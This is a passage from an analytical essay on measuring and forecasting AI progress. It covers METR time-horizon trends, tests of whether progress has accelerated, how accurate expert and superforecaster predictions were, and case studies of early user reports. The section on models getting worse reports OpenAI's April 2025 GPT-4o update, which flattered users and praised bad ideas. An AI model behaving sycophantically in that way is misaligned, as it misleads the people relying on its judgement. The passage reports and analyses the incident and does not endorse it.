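METR responded by adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because real times are expensive to collect and few good programmers can take a month off to attempt a task. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs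 $8,000.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. METR's chart is therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about what any one model can do. The estimated pace could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. The reanalysis had no data to test for that.

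Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with using the chart to measure the pace of progress. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AIs. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 falls in that range, so the chart may exaggerate how much AI improved in those years.

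### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to some date and checked how well they predicted the next six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This guards against the common mistake of choosing a curve because it fits past results well. A flexible curve will nearly always fit them better than a straight line, but it may not predict better.

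Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained their models for. WeirdML also had only a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would have been hard to detect.

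The three positive results are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index. All three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. The safest conclusion is that progress has sped up on work that computers can check.

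The speed-up also took a long time to establish. METR's original paper on time horizons, which pointed to a possible speed-up in 2024, came out in March 2025, roughly a year after the breakpoint that Ho and colleagues later estimated. Epoch's fuller test came a year after that. Progress may have accelerated again since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before.

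*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record up to August 2026, using a sample of 62 AI systems. Of 71 substantive measurements, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. These share tasks and statistical choices, so if METR has made a systematic error, it could affect all 52. Forecasters have even less data for predicting capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Companies had stopped disclosing compute for their best closed models, and METR's horizons in the sample covered no models with downloadable weights.

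Costa also compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test. Across seven models measured on both, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. With so few models the estimate is rough, and the true figure could be from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting could see a seven-month doubling time shrink to less than six months although the models were the same. METR's longer tasks of November 2026 raise the same issue.

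### Gradual gains in ordinary work

METR's curve is steep, so as the horizon grows, models go fairly quickly from nearly always failing tasks of a given length to nearly always completing them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT looked for the same pattern in ordinary jobs and mostly didn't find it (*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, 2026). They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, had over 40 models do them, and asked people with experience of each job to grade the results. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without edits as at least minimally sufficient. The study is still running and has more than 17,000 gradings so far.

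Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, for example from 60% to about 52% when tasks were ten times as long. On a curve of METR's type with β equal to 1, the same tenfold increase would lower the pass rate to 13%. Success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in spring 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025, and across task lengths the rate rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

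When success rates rise this gradually, there may be no date on which the shift happened. Suppose one observer calls AI "able to do" a task at a 50% success rate and another waits for 60%. If the rate rises 8 to 11 percentage points a year, the second will announce the shift about a year after the first, even if both have seen the same results. Claims about who was first therefore need a stated success rate, and much of enthusiasts' apparent lead over sceptics could come from different standards rather than from noticing sooner.

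A flat curve also makes the time horizon misleading as a headline figure. When task length hardly affects success, a small rise in the success rate greatly increases the task length at which models succeed half the time. This is why the same MIT data imply a doubling time of 3.8 months, about as short as METR's.

Still, an average over thousands of tasks can look smooth while individual tasks change abruptly. GPT-5 always solved a third of METR's tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that abrupt change is common on single tasks. Someone who uses AI for one particular job may well see it go from useless to reliable with a single release. The MIT sample also left out tasks that GPT-4 rated as unlikely to save time, and a low bar for success hides improvements in quality above it.

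### How long results take to appear

AI companies publish their own scores on the day of release, but they choose which ones. Forecasters who want an independent figure have to wait. METR keeps a dated log of additions to its time horizon chart. Comparing those dates with the models' public release dates (or, for Mythos Preview, the announcement date) gives the delay.

| Model | Released | METR result | Delay in days |
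|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
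| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

The median delay between a model's release and METR's result is 31 days. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so METR must have had early access to any model whose result came out on the day of release or the day after. The delays depend more on access and staff time than on how hard a model is to measure. METR says it can't promise to cover every important model, and its log listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a result.

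After Mythos Preview, METR added no new points to the chart until the November update, more than six months later. For most of that time, the old tasks were too easy for the best models and the new ones weren't ready. Anyone who used a public model from its first day and noticed a new ability within a month would have matched METR's typical speed, and would have been much faster than METR that summer.

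### Sources of error, and what testers do about them

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well from memory, which produces false alarms. To guard against this, METR keeps many of its tasks private and uses only model providers that agree not to retain the data. Other testers keep writing new questions, but Costa points out that each refresh changes the test, so the new version must be linked to the old scale. Comparing benchmarks also helps. If a model does far better on one test than its ECI score predicts, contamination is one explanation. Another is that the company trained hard for that kind of work, which is how Ho and colleagues interpret Claude's coding scores. In that case, the ability may be real but narrow.

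The reliance on tasks that are easy to score is harder to fix, because real work often has no automatic check. METR itself found that AIs do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for internal work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

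Part of that gap may be an artefact. The benchmark horizons in the comparison were converted from ECI scores, which adds error. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible. If more than one in five are, no model can reach 80%. A constant gap would matter little for noticing shifts, since a jump on the benchmark would still mean a jump at work. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that holds up, a jump on a benchmark of checkable tasks is fairly weak evidence of a jump in messier work.

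METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR's researchers graded new AI evaluations that models had designed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of these evaluations useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend.

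Weak elicitation causes the opposite error. Testers miss an ability that a model has, and users with better tools may find it first. METR tries to prevent this by choosing a scaffold for each model and checking that the model had a large enough token budget. Costa recommends measuring performance at several budgets, because a single fixed budget can understate a model's ability or even change how models rank.

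Better elicitation makes models harder to compare, because if each new model gets the best tools of its day, some of the measured progress comes from the tools. WeirdML holds the conditions fixed, and it is the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration. Much of the speed-up on other measures may have come from tools and longer reasoning, or five attempts without tools may simply be too few to reveal what newer models can do.

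## Researchers' opinions and forecasts, scored against events

Benchmarks can only measure models that already exist, but researchers might give earlier warning if they expect an ability before a test confirms it. Several projects now record researchers' forecasts and compare them with what happens. Since about 2021, AI has usually done better than nearly all of these researchers predicted.

### Who answers, and how soon anyone sees the answers

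The longest-running source is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group put almost the same questions as in 2016 to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In October 2023 it widened the survey to six venues and got 2,778 replies, up from 738. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060.

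ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, so researchers may have been reacting to a real capability shift. But the forecast dates are sensitive to how the answers are analysed and how the questions are framed. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, then combines the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps depend on judgement calls. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that different framings of the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the forecast moved between the surveys. AI Impacts asked similar questions each time, though, so the change between surveys is more trustworthy than either date.

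AI Impacts has taken longer to release the results of each successive survey. It published the 2022 survey on 3 August, in the last month of collecting answers. The 2023 results took about three months. The group ran another survey in December 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent figures the following July in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the new results should be out soon. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the October 2023 survey as the latest large one. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) links to a copy of the December 2024 results that went online in September 2026, 21 months after people answered.

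The Forecasting Research Institute asks more questions that events can settle within a few years. It also recruits superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and published the first scores three years later. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and runs a survey every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and came out eight weeks after the survey closed.

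Individual researchers who post dated predictions on their blogs have no such delay. They are few, however, and they choose which questions to answer.

### How the forecasts scored

In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model that month scored 50%. Participants in a 2022 tournament on existential risk also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

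| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts came closer on all four, but these outcomes all depended on the general pace of AI, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

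On climate technology, experts did worse than superforecasters. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate on the price of green hydrogen, again because they expected too much progress. Experts seem to expect more of technology than superforecasters do, which makes their forecasts more accurate in fast-moving fields and less accurate in slow ones. Some of their advantage on AI could be optimism that happened to be right.

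Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, scored more recent forecasts in October 2026. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly. The table gives some of the forecasts behind these conclusions. Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's.

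| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
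| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

Even optimists made low programming forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a forecast of 60% by 2030 on the test's hard problems was enough to place a superforecaster in the most optimistic quarter.

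The time horizon figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts, contrary to Todd's ranking. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest published horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks earlier, but METR didn't publish the model's result until 8 May. Panellists therefore predicted that AI would reach about three and a half hours by December when a model that could manage three hours already existed, though few of them could have tried it.

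Those forecasts now look much too low. From its November tests, METR estimated that the best models succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take people about a working week. If their success rate falls with task length as Mythos Preview's did, they would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people nearly 8 hours. In the spring survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 8 hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

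The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. LEAP's experts expected it sooner. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help solve such a problem by 2030, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median of 60% for 2040.

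In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2054 median was therefore about 28 years late, and it went online in the same month as OpenAI's solution. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly because solving hard problems with known answers seemed as if it might be much easier for AI than having new insights.

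Todd suggests that anyone who read company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that, of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

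These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and counts a prediction as a miss even if it comes true a month late. Todd looks at how late the predictions were. But Hinton's prediction, made before the current boom, is already five years overdue, so Todd's rule shouldn't be applied to every famous forecaster.

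Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agrees that there has been none.

### A forecast that lasted 50 days

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra had added a little in case progress had sped up. On 20 February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14.5 hours, which it soon corrected to about 12. By 5 March, Cotra had raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

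The 12-hour figure was so uncertain that Cotra didn't take it literally and found results on individual tasks more persuasive. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra also cited work outside METR in which agents had built a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would have taken people weeks or months. The revision therefore rested partly on what developers had got agents to build, which METR's tasks were too short to measure.

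Cotra may have overcorrected after being surprised, and the new guess may turn out to be too high. METR's November figure of about a working week is nearer to 40 hours than to 100, although it comes from a different set of tasks. If that figure holds, Cotra's most accurate estimate of the year was the 80th percentile from January.

Other forecasters revised their timelines for similar reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened theirs in April after METR's new results, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, did so again in November after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. When several experts revise their forecasts after reading the same METR chart, their revisions add little evidence beyond the chart itself.

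Large panels change their views much less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters moved the most, which is consistent with their catching up with experts on time horizons. But a rise like the experts', a fifth of a level in nine months, would give little warning of a capability shift.

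### Why the forecasts were slow

Todd blames his early errors mainly on expecting progress to slow again. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Cotra's January forecast fits this explanation well, because most of its error seems to have come from choosing which trend to extend. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, that pace gives 38 to 49 hours by the end of 2026, while the older trend gives less than 20. METR's November result is in line with the faster pace. The April estimates used results that Cotra didn't have, but there were already signs of a speed-up in January.

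Todd also admits to misreading low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% can look like a gain of two points rather than a doubling. Both of Todd's clear misses among the LEAP questions were on benchmarks scored in percentages, which is consistent with this mistake.

Misreading low scores probably made some forecasts worse, but expecting too slow a pace explains more of the errors. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to go from 32% at the end of 2026 to 97% in 2030, so the odds of a correct answer would double about every eight months. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, they doubled about every two months. The forecast was therefore too slow even when measured in odds, a scale that treats low scores correctly. Forecasters also underestimated MMLU, where scores were already far above zero, and time horizons, which aren't percentages.

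Another possibility is that many forecasters rarely use AI and so don't know what it can do. If this mattered a lot, people in the AI industry should expect faster progress than economists or policy researchers do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between these groups, or between them and computer scientists. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because an economist may use AI much more than a computer scientist does.

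None of these projects appears to have published a comparison of forecasters' accuracy by how much they use AI, so there is no good evidence that heavy users forecast better. Company leaders, who can use the newest models before almost anyone, came closest in Todd's comparison. But they also have a financial interest in fast progress, and because nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress in this period, an optimist would have scored well without special knowledge. The institute says it wants to identify the panellists who did best on questions like the programming one, and it could then easily ask them how they use AI.

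### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

A survey by Anthropic gives some indirect evidence on whether daily use of AI changes what people notice. In August 2026 the company put mostly the same questions to its own staff, who build and use frontier models, and to American adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The survey asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

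The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers.

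On the whole, Anthropic staff didn't rate today's AI much higher than the public did, which suggests that daily use didn't mainly reveal abilities other people had missed. Staff may instead have learned how fast AI is improving, because they have watched new models replace old ones up close and had access to some before release. But people who expect fast progress are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and staff gain financially if progress is fast. The survey can't separate these explanations.

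The two groups don't fully agree about the present either. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other adults said a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less with AI. Staff probably do more of the work AI is good at, such as programming, so both groups could be describing their own jobs correctly. The survey's wording may also have made the groups look more alike than they are. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

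The answers about the present are more useful for telling whether a shift has already happened than the gap between 39% and 91%, which mostly measures how fast people expect AI to improve. Nobody can score the 2030 answers yet. On shorter-term questions, the people who expected faster progress have usually been closer, which slightly favours the staff. The public's expectations may also be rising. When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points, the largest change on any question. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution that month, which may have contributed, but a difference of that size between two online samples could have other causes.

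## Early users' reports, case by case

Anthropic's survey compares what large groups believed in a single month, so it can't show who noticed a particular change first. To find that out, we need to compare the dates of users' posts with the dates of published tests. Enough of both survive to do this for GPT-3's arithmetic in 2020, coding agents in the winter of 2025–26, AI-written security reports in early 2026, and two drops in quality in 2025.

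### Step-by-step arithmetic in 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and its paper showed the model failing at most multiplication. By July, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model writes the story, could pay for a mode that ran on GPT-3. In *NN Inner Monologue*, the independent writer Gwern reports that these players and other early users usually got a wrong answer when they asked GPT-3 for it outright, but could get the right one by inventing a character who talked through the problem step by step.

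Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* dates two posts by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid to 17 July 2020, one of them about getting GPT-3 to try out possible answers in turn. Players on the forum 4chan made the same discovery that month. Alex Reisner told their story in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, and Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities* summarises the article. Another early user, Zachary Robertson, posted a way to make GPT-3 add up a list by breaking the job into steps. Robertson, now a PhD student at Stanford, seems to remember little about it.

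Gwern's explanation is that GPT-3 has no working memory except the text it has already written, so written steps serve as scratch paper. Small gains at each step also multiply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem 59% of the time, and raising its accuracy per step to 99% raises that to 95%.

Seven months after KaryoKleptid's posts, Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) credited both KaryoKleptid and Robertson, and noted that users had mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media. The paper gave examples of step-by-step prompting but no scores. In one example, GPT-3 was given f(x) = x*x and asked for f(f(3)), and it worked its way to 27 instead of the correct answer, 81.

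Researchers took longer to measure the effect properly. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that Nye and colleagues had models write out intermediate steps on "scratchpads", work that Gwern dates to 2021. The best-known paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), came out in January 2022, 18 months after KaryoKleptid's posts. In its current version, adding a few worked examples to the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a set of school maths problems. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that an instruction to think step by step was enough, without any examples. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) reports that this raised the score on one arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7%, though the model was a later version of GPT-3 than the players had used.

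Researchers added an explanation. A player in 2020 could reasonably have thought that the trick was to treat the model as a person, and one 4chan user said roughly that. Wei and colleagues tested some other explanations. Performance barely changed when the model printed a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, or when it gave its reasoning after the answer. They also found that the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, which players with access to one large model could not have discovered.

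The players' reports were hard to recognise as important. Someone who pasted Robertson's opening line into AI Dungeon got a useless reply. In August, another player worked out that the first reply in the game's custom mode came from the older GPT-2, so anyone who gave up after one reply had tested the wrong model. Many other claims about GPT-3 were also circulating, and on 19 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the hype was "way too much".

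Access gave the players an advantage over some researchers. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports 157 tests that a colleague ran for Marcus and Davis in August 2020 because OpenAI had refused them access. Players needed only a subscription and could try as many prompts as they liked.

### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes with little supervision. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the hype about such agents exaggerated. In late January 2026 he wrote that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". He had gone from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December. The blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* collects these statements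 and a similar one from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has an obvious commercial interest in such claims.

Karpathy's earlier doubts make the January report more persuasive. Those doubts may also have been right at the time, because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out afterwards, on 24 November and 11 December.

Formal tests showed an improvement at about the same time, but its size depended on the test. On release day, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% two months earlier. On 19 December, METR reported a more striking gain, with a time horizon of about five hours, compared with a little over two for GPT-5. This was a week before Karpathy wrote, on 26 December, that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and more than a month before the post about a threshold.

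Early access to a model didn't guarantee that users noticed what was new about it. The programmer Simon Willison used Opus 4.5 before its release to make extensive changes to a software library. When the preview ended, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He wrote on 24 November that this kind of work was a poor way to tell the two models apart. On 4 January, he called Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an inflection point.

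Both of Willison's impressions could be right. Suppose an agent fails at a job if it makes a single mistake, and a new model raises its reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step. On a five-step job, its success rate rises from 95% to 99.5%, which few people would notice. On a 100-step job, it rises from 37% to 90%. Programmers would see a sudden change when they started handing over long jobs, even if the models had improved steadily.

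Other developers date the change to about the same time. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* reports a talk in May 2026 in which Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said that AI tools had become good enough for many people in the previous six months. The last two versions of the kernel, the core of Linux, had contained about 20% more commits (individual changes to the code) than earlier ones. That figure is better evidence than an impression, but it doesn't show how many of the extra commits were due to AI.

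Not everyone agreed on the date. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026) thought AI had started getting really good in December 2024. Programmers also read one another's posts, so their reports weren't independent. The strongest support for the reports came in November 2026, about ten months after Karpathy's, when METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up since October 2025.

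### Security reports that turned out to be real

In 2025 the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman was joking about security reports that AI had made up, which he put at about one a week (LWN, *Quote of the week*, 2025). In March 2026 he told *The Register* that "the world switched". Willison quotes him recalling that the bad reports had been "kind of funny" only months before.

Kroah-Hartman had also tried the tools. According to Slashdot, one crude prompt produced 60 problems with a fix for each. About two-thirds of the fixes were right but needed tidying up. The rest were wrong, though they still pointed to a fairly real problem. Few user reports include a count like this, but it covers only one attempt and doesn't show how many bugs the AI missed.

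At curl, Daniel Stenberg also saw poor reports stop in March 2026, but one user, Joshua Rogers, had already sent the project good AI-assisted reports in September 2025. Rogers gave Stenberg a long list of possible flaws, and by early October Stenberg had merged 22 fixes and had more than twice as many issues left to check. In early 2026, many more people became able to do what Rogers had done.

Sixteen months before Kroah-Hartman's remark, researchers had already shown publicly that AI could find real flaws. In November 2024 Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3. In August 2025 the finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real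 ones that they hadn't.

Heelan's figures help explain why maintainers were still getting junk reports. In 100 attempts to find a flaw that Heelan already knew about, o3 found it 8 times and reported a flaw that wasn't there 28 times. An expert could sort through that output and make a discovery, but someone who forwarded all of it would have sent maintainers more than three false reports for every true one. For maintainers, the shift came when the tools, or the people using them, became reliable enough that most reports were right.

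By May 2026, Torvalds described the kernel's security list as overrun with duplicates because different people were reporting the same bugs. The number of reports therefore overstated the number of flaws. But the duplicates are also a sign that the ability to find these bugs had become common, since a bug that only one person could find would be reported only once.

Official testers said the most about a different skill, exploiting flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. Maintainers mostly see the flaws that people find, so they could easily have missed a jump in exploitation. Mythos also can't explain much of what Kroah-Hartman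 saw, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic had it before April.

### When a model gets worse

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised bad ideas, and by 27 April Sam Altman had agreed that it was too flattering. OpenAI started withdrawing the update the next day and published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

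The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it trusted the good results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong. Methods for measuring flattery were already available in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic.

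Users in the trial liked the update, and OpenAI thought that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had helped cause the flattery. Someone who rates a single reply may well enjoy a compliment, but will realise that the model compliments everybody only after several conversations or after seeing a stranger's screenshot.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fall in quality that was harder to identify. From 5 August a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users complained throughout the month, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. It began investigating in late August and published its account on 17 September.

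The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it cut accuracy on those requests from 80% to 60%, average accuracy would fall by only 0.16 points, while the chance error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.3 points. Some users could notice the fault much more easily, because the system tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, so they could get one bad answer after another. Anthropic also said that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules kept engineers from looking at many of the conversations users complained about.

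These users were right that quality had fallen, but many wrongly suspected Anthropic of weakening the model on purpose to save money. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand, and although that is only its word, the three faults explain the complaints well.

### The dates compared

The table gives the earliest clear user report and research result in each case. There may well be earlier posts that nobody has collected.

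| Change | User report | Research measurement | Wide recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
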